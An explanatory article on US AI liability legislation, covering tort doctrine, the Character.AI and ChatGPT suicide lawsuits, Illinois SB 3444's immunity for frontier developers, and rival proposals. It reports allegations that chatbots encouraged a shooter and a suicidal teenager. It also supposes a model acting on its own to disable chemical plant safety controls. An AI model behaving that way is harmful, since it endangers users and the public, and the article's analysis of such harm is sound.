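# AI liability legislation: how developers could turn it into protection from suits, and how to draft against that

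## What can AI developers be sued for, and what would protect them?

AI liability legislation determines who pays when an artificial intelligence system injures someone. In the United States it builds on tort law, the mostly state-level law that lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would add to that law by classifying AI systems as products and giving people a federal claim against their developers. Other proposals would limit liability. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals protect companies that follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A liability shield is any provision that removes, narrows or caps what a developer must pay.

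A bill can impose a safety duty on AI developers and also shield them from lawsuits, so a law that looks like a burden may leave them better protected than they were without it. To tell whether it does, one has to know what an injured person can already sue for.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most injury suits rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. To win, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

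Duty depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and courts hesitate to make one party answer for another's crime. OpenAI relies on both points in a Florida federal case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that its chatbot ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

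Whether a developer breached its duty of care depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, and common industry practice does not settle that. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this comparison as a formula: omitting a precaution is negligent when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and would lower the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would save an expected $10 million, so under the formula a developer that skips it is negligent, even if all its competitors skip it too.

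Outsiders rarely know any of those numbers for an AI model. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' testing and governance as opaque, which makes liability hard to establish. A plaintiff can demand internal records through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, but usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting far with it. Published standards help somewhat. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court may use even a voluntary framework such as NIST's to decide what reasonable practice is.

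Plaintiffs can also sue under product liability law. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product is liable for harm the product causes, even without proof of fault. The defect may be in the product's manufacture or design, or it may be a missing warning. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

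All of this applies only if an AI system counts as a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, excludes services, and whether software is a product has long been debatable. A defect is also harder to establish in a system that its developer keeps changing after release. UIC Law Library notes a dispute over whether to judge such a system by its average performance, its inherent risk or the control its user has. The choice matters because a chatbot that answers most people well may fail disastrously with a few.

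Causation is often the hardest element to prove. The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach or defect, and that the link is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. This is difficult because even a model's developer cannot fully explain why the model produced a given answer. The injury may also depend on what several other parties did, including the deployer (a person or business that puts someone else's model to use) and a user who makes their own choices.

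Damage is easy to show after a death, but in other cases the need to prove it can defeat a claim, since courts restrict negligence suits over purely financial loss and generally award nothing for a danger that never came to pass. In a catastrophe, by contrast, the loss could exceed everything the developer owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term judgment-proofness for a firm's lack of enough assets to cover its potential liabilities. Such a firm has too little reason to guard against the largest harms, however much the law entitles its victims to claim.

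### Two chatbot cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app, in a federal court in Florida after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She also sued the company's founders and Google. Her suit and others like it included claims of negligence, wrongful death, product liability and deceptive trade practices (Fortune, 2026).

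The defendants argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", the Daily Journal reported, which left the question open. The company might have lost the argument even if she had found that the output was speech, because the Constitution does not protect all speech, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks observed in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Conway also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check would count as such a defect.

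The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or, with good cause, to reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune reported that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. Conway's ruling has encouraged other plaintiffs, but it is one trial judge's decision at an early stage. It binds no other court and did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

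Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family brings seven claims. Four are product claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are an unfair competition claim, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action for the claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

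The parents build their case on OpenAI's own decisions. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. They say it then removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. If the parents can prove this, the abandoned rule is evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger and had already built a safer design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of having technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and choosing not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

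OpenAI contests causation, arguing in a November 2025 filing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using the chatbot exactly as the company had programmed it to behave (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

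Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives internet platforms immunity for what their users post, probably does not protect OpenAI in this dispute. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that it does not apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output.

Raine is still undecided. On February 3, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated it with eleven other suits and paused all twelve until a trial judge took charge. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The litigation could last years. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

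If a broad immunity for chatbot developers had been in force in 2024, Garcia's case would have ended at the motion to dismiss, and she would have had little bargaining power. The Raines would have no chance of putting OpenAI's safety decisions before a jury.

### The devices that reduce liability

Legislators can limit an injured person's claim in many ways, some much more restrictive than others. The clauses below are invented examples, ordered from most to least restrictive.

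| Device | Invented clause | What the injured person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Immunity**: the defendant cannot be liable for a given kind of harm | "A developer is not liable for any injury that its model causes." | Nothing from the developer |
| **Preemption**: federal law displaces state law, here including tort law | "No state may enforce any law, including tort law, against a developer of AI models." | Nothing, unless Congress supplies a federal claim |
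| **Safe harbor**: protection for those who meet stated conditions | "A developer that publishes an annual safety report is not liable for injuries its model causes." | Nothing if the developer met the conditions; otherwise the whole claim |
| **Affirmative defense**: a defense that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it | "A developer is not liable if it proves that it followed a recognized risk framework." | The whole claim, unless the developer proves its defense |
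| **Higher fault standard**: carelessness is no longer enough | "A developer is liable only for injuries that it causes recklessly." | Full compensation, but only on proof that the developer consciously disregarded a serious risk |
| **Cap**: a ceiling on payment | "A developer's total liability for one incident may not exceed $10 million." | Compensation up to a ceiling that all victims share |
| **Rebuttable presumption**: the court takes something as true until the other side disproves it | "A court shall presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model passed an independent audit." | The whole claim, with a harder task in proving breach |
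| **Denial of a private right of action**: injured people cannot sue under the statute | "Only the attorney general may sue for a violation of this act." | Every ordinary tort claim, but none under the statute |
| **Indemnity**, in the strict sense: someone else pays what the defendant owes | "The state shall pay any part of a judgment against a developer that exceeds $100 million." | Full compensation, partly from another payer |

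The details of a clause can move it up or down this order. Preemption that reaches only state licensing rules would leave tort claims untouched. A safe harbor benefits injured people only as far as its conditions are demanding. If a developer can qualify with a report that any company could write in a week, the clause is close to plain immunity. Many safe harbors are affirmative defenses, and their effect depends on who has to produce the evidence. A developer has to disclose some of its records if it must prove in court that it followed a framework, but not if it can end the case by showing a certificate.

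A cap on total damages covers less of each victim's loss as the number of victims grows. If 100 families each prove losses of $1 million, a $10 million cap leaves each family with a tenth of its loss. A higher fault standard protects a company even when there is only one victim, because a company that never looked for a danger can say that it never consciously disregarded one. Bills also combine these devices, as Illinois SB 3444 did by pairing safety reports with immunity.

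Indemnity comes last because the injured person is paid in full, provided the substitute payer has the money. In political debate, people often use the word to mean immunity, which is nearly the opposite for the victim. Taxpayers, customers or insurers pay for indemnity, and it also reduces safety. Trout describes the general problem of moral hazard, in which a party that has passed its risk to someone else has less incentive to take care.

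A statute that denies a private right of action does not by itself shield developers from other suits. Suppose a new statute requires developers to test how chatbots respond to suicidal users, and only the attorney general can enforce it. A parent cannot sue for breach of the statute but can still sue for negligence or a defective product, as before. The statute may even help the parent, because in many states violating a safety statute can itself establish breach of the duty of care, a doctrine called negligence per se. Four of the eight suits in the original motion for coordination include such theories, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors.

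The clause "This act creates no private right of action" leaves tort law unchanged, but a slightly broader one, such as "No person may bring a civil action over conduct that this act governs", also abolishes the parent's negligence claim. A third version might keep the claim but forbid the parent to use a violation of the act as evidence. A savings clause, which states what other laws and claims a statute leaves intact, can remove doubt about which claims survive.

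Public enforcement can run alongside private suits. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over allegedly false claims of safety, and lawyers for private individuals filed four more cases the same day (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Neither kind of suit substitutes well for the other, because an attorney general chooses which cases to bring, and penalties generally go to the state rather than to a bereaved family.

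### What counts as capture

A liability shield can be bad policy even if nobody schemed to get it. To say that developers obtained it for themselves is to allege capture, in which a regulated industry acts to steer law or regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The best-known version of this idea is in the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler reasoned that a few firms with a great deal at stake will organize and offer politicians votes and money, while each member of the public loses too little to make it worth fighting, or even finding out. His examples included subsidies and barriers to new competitors. A liability shield works much like a subsidy, since injured people absorb a cost that the firm would otherwise have paid.

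If industries usually get the regulation they want, though, capture becomes too easy to allege, because almost any law benefits some company. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture must give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that opponents can challenge and evidence can overturn. They must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

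The sponsor of a bill on chatbot harm might change "negligently" to "recklessly" in committee. A critic might say that the public interest requires developers to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Evidence that negligence suits were driving useful crisis-support tools off the market would count against that view. If the view holds up, the amendment moves the bill away from the public interest. To show capture, the critic also needs evidence tying the change to the industry, such as a company's draft containing the same words or a record of meetings before the vote. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where a law still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no law or an entirely new one. A safety statute is strongly captured if its liability shield harms people more than its duties help them.

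A developer's support for a bill does not meet this test. The company may want one set of rules in place of fifty, or expect something harsher if the bill fails. It may already do what the bill requires and want its competitors to bear the same expense, or it may agree with the policy. In the San Francisco litigation, for example, the plaintiffs in seven suits asked for the ChatGPT cases to be coordinated, arguing that this would save effort and avoid inconsistent rulings. OpenAI filed a brief in favor and the Raines, who had brought a separate suit, opposed it. OpenAI's support was therefore weak evidence that coordination was a maneuver against the families suing it. Opposition to a bill is equally weak evidence, since a company can fight a bill in public while its lobbyists negotiate an exemption that makes it harmless to the company.

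## How did an Illinois bill turn safety reports into immunity?

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, official bill history, 2026). Most of the bill describes two safety documents that a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, would publish on its website. The bill is easy to mistake for a transparency law, and Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reported that it would require companies to publish their safety requirements and a transparency report.

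The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* imposes no such duty. A developer that published nothing would not violate the act or face a penalty. It would only forgo the protection in section 10, under which a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it published the documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. SB 3444 is a safe harbor, in the terms used above, because a developer that meets its conditions is immune from claims based on negligence or strict liability.

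### Which harms the immunity covers

The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. An event counts as a critical harm only if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage.

The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. These limits make the immunity narrower than some news coverage suggested. If criminals used a model to help with a cyberattack that they directed throughout, and it destroyed $2 billion of property, their victims could sue the developer as before, but the developer could be immune if the model carried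 out the attack on its own.

Neither Megan Garcia's suit nor the Raines' would have met the bill's threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, since each concerns one death. However, the bill does not require the deaths or injuries to come from a single incident, so a developer facing many similar suits might try to count the harms together. It would then have to argue that its own chatbot had done something that would be a crime if a person did it, and few companies would want to make that argument to a jury.

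Perversely, the threshold can leave a developer owing less for a more damaging accident. Suppose a model acting alone disables the safety controls at several chemical plants, and nobody is hurt. If the damage comes to $900 million, ordinary tort law applies, and the plants' owners can recover all of it if they prove their case. If it comes to $1.1 billion, a developer that met the bill's conditions owes nothing. An owner who lost $5 million could recover all of it after the smaller accident but nothing after the larger one, even if the developer had been equally careless both times. A $1 billion cap on liability would at least have left the victims of the larger accident $1 billion to share.

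Defendants usually argue that the damage was small, but in a lawsuit over such an accident, the developer would want to prove that it exceeded $1 billion, and the victims would want to prove that it did not. A person's right to compensation could also depend on how many other people were hurt. For example, a claim that looked sound when 98 people were seriously injured might fail once two more fell ill.

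The threshold affects which precautions a developer has reason to take. A 2% chance of a $900 million accident exposes it to $18 million in expected damages, but the same chance of a $1.1 billion accident exposes it to none, so it has more reason to prevent the smaller accident. A developer that let an accident grow to reach the threshold would not be protected, because that would be intentional or reckless.

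### Why recklessness is hard to prove

The bill does not define recklessness, which ordinarily requires conscious disregard of a serious risk. If managers read an internal warning that their model could help someone make a nerve agent and released the model unchanged, a jury might well find them reckless. If the company's tests were too superficial to reveal the problem, the company was probably only negligent, and the bill would protect it.

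Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, criticized this standard in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are not usually judged by whether they acted intentionally or recklessly. This is strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting. It is not settled whether training an AI model belongs in the same category, so a victim today would more likely have to prove negligence or a product defect. Under SB 3444, a victim's case would be much harder to prove than even a negligence claim.

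The bill protects a developer that "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" the harm, but it does not specify whether the developer must prove that it was not reckless or the victim must prove that it was. This could decide a case, because most of the evidence about what the company knew would be in the company's own files.

### What the developer has to publish

The first document is a safety and security protocol, which the developer writes for itself. It must summarize at a high level the developer's tests for critical harm, the results that would count as dangerous, its safeguards and its cybersecurity. It must also cover monitoring after release and how the developer decides that a model needs further assessment.

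The bill sets no minimum standard for a developer's safety protocol. The protocol has to explain "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so a developer could comply by writing that none will. For each danger threshold, the protocol needs only an "illustrative summary" of the actions the developer "may take". A developer could promise two days of testing by its own staff, carry it out and satisfy this part of the bill. In a negligence case, a jury could decide that two days was far too little.

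The developer must also have "adhered to" the protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model". On the natural reading, it does not have to keep following the protocol after release to stay immune. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm once it deploys the model, but a company that cut its monitoring team a week after release would still be immune unless the cut was reckless. Yet monitoring is the precaution most likely to catch a user who is trying to build a weapon.

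The second document is a transparency report, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. It summarizes the developer's assessment results and the steps the developer took to address any risks it found. The results do not have to be good, and some developers have already reported worrying ones. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told the Illinois Senate that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models may meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, Cutinello reported.

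A candid report could still hurt the developer in court, as proof that it knew of a danger, so the developer has a reason to keep its reports vague. The bill makes this easy by letting the developer redact either document to protect model security, trade secrets or proprietary information. The developer decides which redactions are appropriate and does not have to give any regulator a complete copy. A victim who suspects that the developer ignored its protocol would have to draft a complaint from the redacted version, because discovery usually comes later.

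Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, so he was not a neutral observer. The bill's text supports his view that the requirement was very weak, but "near total" leaves out the exception for recklessness.

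### Ways to qualify without publishing

A developer could gain immunity for a new model without publishing either document if it did "not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. The word "reasonably" would let a court reject a careless comparison, but the developer would make the comparison itself and would not have to publish it. A company that released frequent upgrades could evaluate each one privately and find little change from the last, even as the total change became large.

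A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The bill required only that the developer agree to them. If the developer later violated the code, it might have to answer to European authorities, but nothing in the Illinois bill would take away its immunity.

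Alternatively, the developer could sign a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under the agreement, the developer would have to give the agency access to its models, help evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The models would not have to pass any test, and the developer would not have to fix any problems the agency found. In May 2026, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although the announcement had since disappeared from the agency's website. Whether those agreements would have qualified depends on their terms.

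A developer using the federal route would have to certify to the Illinois attorney general that its agreement met these conditions. A false certification would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

The loose drafting also creates a more serious problem. A developer that takes the European or federal route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the rule about recklessness as well as the publishing conditions. A company could argue that its agreement satisfied the whole subsection, so that even recklessness would not make it liable. A court would probably disagree, since a state of mind is not something one can comply with, but a victim might still have to litigate the point.

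Another clause treats a developer as complying with the Illinois act if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California and New York had already passed laws that require the largest developers to adopt and follow safety frameworks. A company obeying California's law could therefore have claimed immunity in Illinois without taking any additional precautions.

Finally, the act would "no longer apply" once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. This would end both the immunity and its conditions, and ordinary tort claims would return unless the federal law displaced them. The bill does not specify how much overlap is enough, or whether a developer would stay immune for a model it released while the act was in force.

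### Would a developer still buy the safeguard?

Suppose a developer can buy a safeguard for $20 million that would cut the chance of a $3 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm from $60 million (0.02 × $3 billion) to $30 million. That $30 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. Under Learned Hand's formula, a developer that goes without it is negligent.

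The developer bases its own calculation on what it would have to pay, so the table adds the price of the safeguard to the damages the developer can expect to owe. The totals apply when the disaster counts as a critical harm, victims can prove their claims and the developer has enough money to pay them. The cap appears twice because legislators could attach it to either kind of liability.

| Liability rule | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with the safeguard | Worth buying? |
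|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $60 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $60 million | $20 million + $30 million = $50 million | Yes |
| Negligence with a $500 million cap | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| Strict liability with a $500 million cap | $10 million | $20 million + $5 million = $25 million | No |
| SB 3444, if the developer qualifies and is not reckless | $0 | $20 million | No |

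Under negligence, a developer that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Under strict liability, it would owe damages with or without the safeguard, but the safeguard halves the chance of having to pay them. The cap limits damages so much that the safeguard costs the developer more than it saves. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the cap exceeded $1 billion under negligence or $2 billion under strict liability. Under SB 3444, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, and victims bear the whole $60 million of expected harm.

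Negligence may work less well than the table suggests. The safeguard would prevent only half of the disasters, and a victim has to show that it would have prevented the one that harmed them. If courts could tell which disasters it would have stopped, a developer without it would expect to pay $30 million, so buying it would still make sense. If nobody could tell, the claim could fail because the victim might be unable to show that the safeguard would more likely than not have worked. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim doesn't have to prove that a particular precaution would have worked.

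SB 3444's exception for recklessness preserves some incentive to buy the safeguard. If a developer without the safeguard had a 10% chance of being found reckless, it would pay $6 million on average, still much less than the safeguard costs. Buying the safeguard would save money only if that chance exceeded one in three. The chance might be that high for a developer that had measured the danger and rejected the safeguard in writing, but probably not for one that had never measured it.

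Developers also have reasons other than lawsuits to prevent disasters, including their reputations and their employees' consciences. And full liability would not deter every company, because bankruptcy limits what a firm worth $500 million can lose, much as the $500 million cap does.

If SB 3444 had made the $20 million safeguard a condition of immunity, a developer would have paid $20 million to avoid $60 million in expected damages. In April, Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology industry group, asked Illinois senators for something similar. He wanted "clear incentives for responsible behavior" without uniform rules for every company, according to IPM Newsroom's *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*. SB 3444 does not provide that incentive, because a developer gets the same immunity with or without the safeguard.

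### OpenAI's support and retreat

Cunningham chaired the Senate subcommittee that considered the bill and presented it there on April 9 as "an initiative of OpenAI". It was one of nearly 50 bills the senators discussed over two days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), the notice for the second day, lists SB 3444 for discussion and schedules no votes.

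OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, Munis reported. The company told Munis it supported greater transparency and risk reduction, and hoped state laws would inform a national framework. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why a developer should be immune.

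At the same hearings, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defended the kind of lawsuit the bill would restrict. Ramakrishnan said tort suits over chatbots were not enough as AI became more powerful, but that they provided "an essential basis" for other laws.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, came out against the bill in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and created a system for reporting dangerous incidents. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according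 to Transformer.

In May, OpenAI changed its position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that Transformer obtained. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path toward national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

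That explanation is hard to reconcile with SB 3444, because immunity is the bill's central provision and comes first in its official summary. A company could plausibly have supported the bill for its duties and overlooked the immunity if there had been a dozen duties and only one clause on liability. But the documents, the European code and the federal agreements matter only as ways to obtain immunity. Without it, the bill would have given developers no reason to publish a protocol.

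Some evidence supports OpenAI's account of its motives. The clauses that recognize European, federal and other states' rules fit a strategy that the company has since promoted openly, which Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could create a national standard in practice by passing laws that mirror one another.

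OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. SB 315 requires outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI's lobbying, had expected the company to oppose audits and was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

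OpenAI may therefore have wanted uniform rules more than immunity, or it may have dropped the immunity because the criticism became too damaging. Cunningham's description links the company to the bill but does not show who wrote the liability clause.

SB 3444 never received a committee vote that spring. The Senate extended the bill's deadline four times, finally to May 22, and that day sent it back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next. Senators can revive the bill from that committee until the legislature's two-year term ends in January 2027.

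## Which other AI laws and bills limit suits in return for safety duties?

SB 3444 is one of several proposals to give developers legal protection in return for safety work. Some of the others require more of developers, and several offer much less protection. The table lists them roughly from the most protection to the least.

| Law or proposal | What must the developer do? | Who checks? | What protection does it get? | What does the injured person keep? |
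|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal bill, 2025) | Publish details of the model and warn professional users of its limits | Nobody in advance; a court after an injury | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the tool | Claims for recklessness or fraud, and any malpractice claim against the professional |
| Private certification (2025 proposal) | Meet a heightened standard of care | A private body that the government authorizes | Protection from tort suits over misuse by users | Tort claims over other harms, and claims under consumer protection and civil rights law |
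| Texas AI statute (in force since 2026) | Discover its own violations, for example by testing | The attorney general | A defense against state penalties | Every ordinary tort claim |
| White House recommendation (November 2026) | Report incidents voluntarily and in good faith | Federal agencies | At least 12 months of leniency from regulators | Every ordinary tort claim |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (state laws) | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The state and, under SB 315, outside auditors | None, although victims cannot sue under the statute itself | Every ordinary tort claim |

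### Immunity when a professional uses the tool

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. It would protect the developer of an AI tool that a radiologist uses to read scans, but not the developer of a chatbot that a teenager confides in, so it would not have affected the Garcia or Raine suits.

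To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden system prompt, any guiding document used in training and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

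These conditions are stricter than those in SB 3444. The developer can redact only the specification, and only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each redaction. A hospital could find out that a diagnostic tool's system prompt includes an instruction to give one confident answer instead of listing alternatives.

However, no agency or auditor reviews the documents. The model card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so common practice largely sets the standard. In the tugboat case described earlier, the court refused to judge what was reasonable by common practice alone. A company that tried its tool on only 50 patients could also qualify by admitting it, because the requirement concerns how well the developer describes its testing, though doctors would at least know to be wary.

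The bill defines an error partly as output that is false or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The immunity therefore covers the foreseeable mistakes that negligence law is meant to deter. An unforeseeable mistake might fall outside this part of the definition, so the developer could face a strict liability claim for the kind of accident it was least able to prevent. The developer could respond that the mistake still counts as an error, because the bill's definition also includes a product's failure to do something it was represented as able to do.

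A developer that discovers a new and material failure mode has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update causes. Suppose a developer learns on June 1 that its tool misreads the dose of a heart drug, and a patient receives an overdose on June 20. The 30 days have not passed, so the patient's family would have to argue that the developer was reckless to stay silent for 19 days, which may well be true if it understood the danger.

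The bill still allows claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work. It doesn't protect the professional, so in many cases the client could sue for malpractice, but that requires fault by the professional. Suppose a tool misses one tumor in 50 because its developer skipped an inexpensive test. The developer discloses the miss rate, and radiologists everywhere adopt the tool because it still does better than they do. A patient whose tumor it misses probably has no claim against the radiologist, who followed accepted practice, or against the developer, which was careless but not reckless.

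Lummis's RISE Act justifies the immunity on the grounds that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful tools, and that professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use. Drug law has a similar rule. In most states, a manufacturer can satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. But that rule covers only warnings, so a patient can still sue over a drug contaminated in the factory, whereas the RISE Act would also bar claims over defects.

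The argument for relying on professionals is strongest when they can catch the error. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI tool cites and find that it does not exist. But a radiologist who uses a tool because it detects patterns people cannot see has no comparable way to check it, so only the developer can prevent the mistake.

### Protection for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom and the Mercatus Center, proposed that the government authorize and oversee private bodies that would certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary. If a certifier validated that a developer had met "a heightened standard of care", the developer would be protected from tort liability for users' misuse of its models.

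Ball argued for private certifiers mainly because AI was advancing so fast. He estimated that algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year while computing also got cheaper, so an expensive capability would cost roughly a tenth as much a year later. He doubted that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough. Since nobody yet knows which approach to governance works best, he wanted several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and verification methods.

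He also wanted certification to apply to companies instead of individual models. Developers update models almost weekly, and a threshold set for today's most advanced model will soon cover much smaller firms. A certifier that examined the whole company could review its internal models and research practices too. The certifier might require resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), monitoring for illicit requests, or government testing before release. It could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

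Ball confined the protection to tort claims because the plan is mainly meant to prevent physical harm and the loss of property, including through fraud and cyberattacks. Developers would remain liable under consumer protection and civil rights laws. He wrote that if certifiers later took on algorithmic bias, developers would need matching protection from civil rights claims. On that principle, each expansion of the certifiers' work would also take away another kind of claim from injured people.

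Much would depend on how a statute defined misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write ransomware is plainly misusing it, but OpenAI has also blamed Adam Raine's death on his misuse of ChatGPT. If a certificate protected OpenAI from misuse claims, the company would have a strong reason to describe every harmful conversation as misuse. A statute could avoid some of this problem by limiting misuse to intentional crimes against other people.

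Certification could secure the $20 million safeguard that SB 3444 failed to require, because a developer facing $60 million in expected damages over misuse would gain by buying it in return for protection from suits. But if a second certifier offers the same protection for a $2 million checklist, the developer saves $18 million by choosing that certifier and going without the safeguard.

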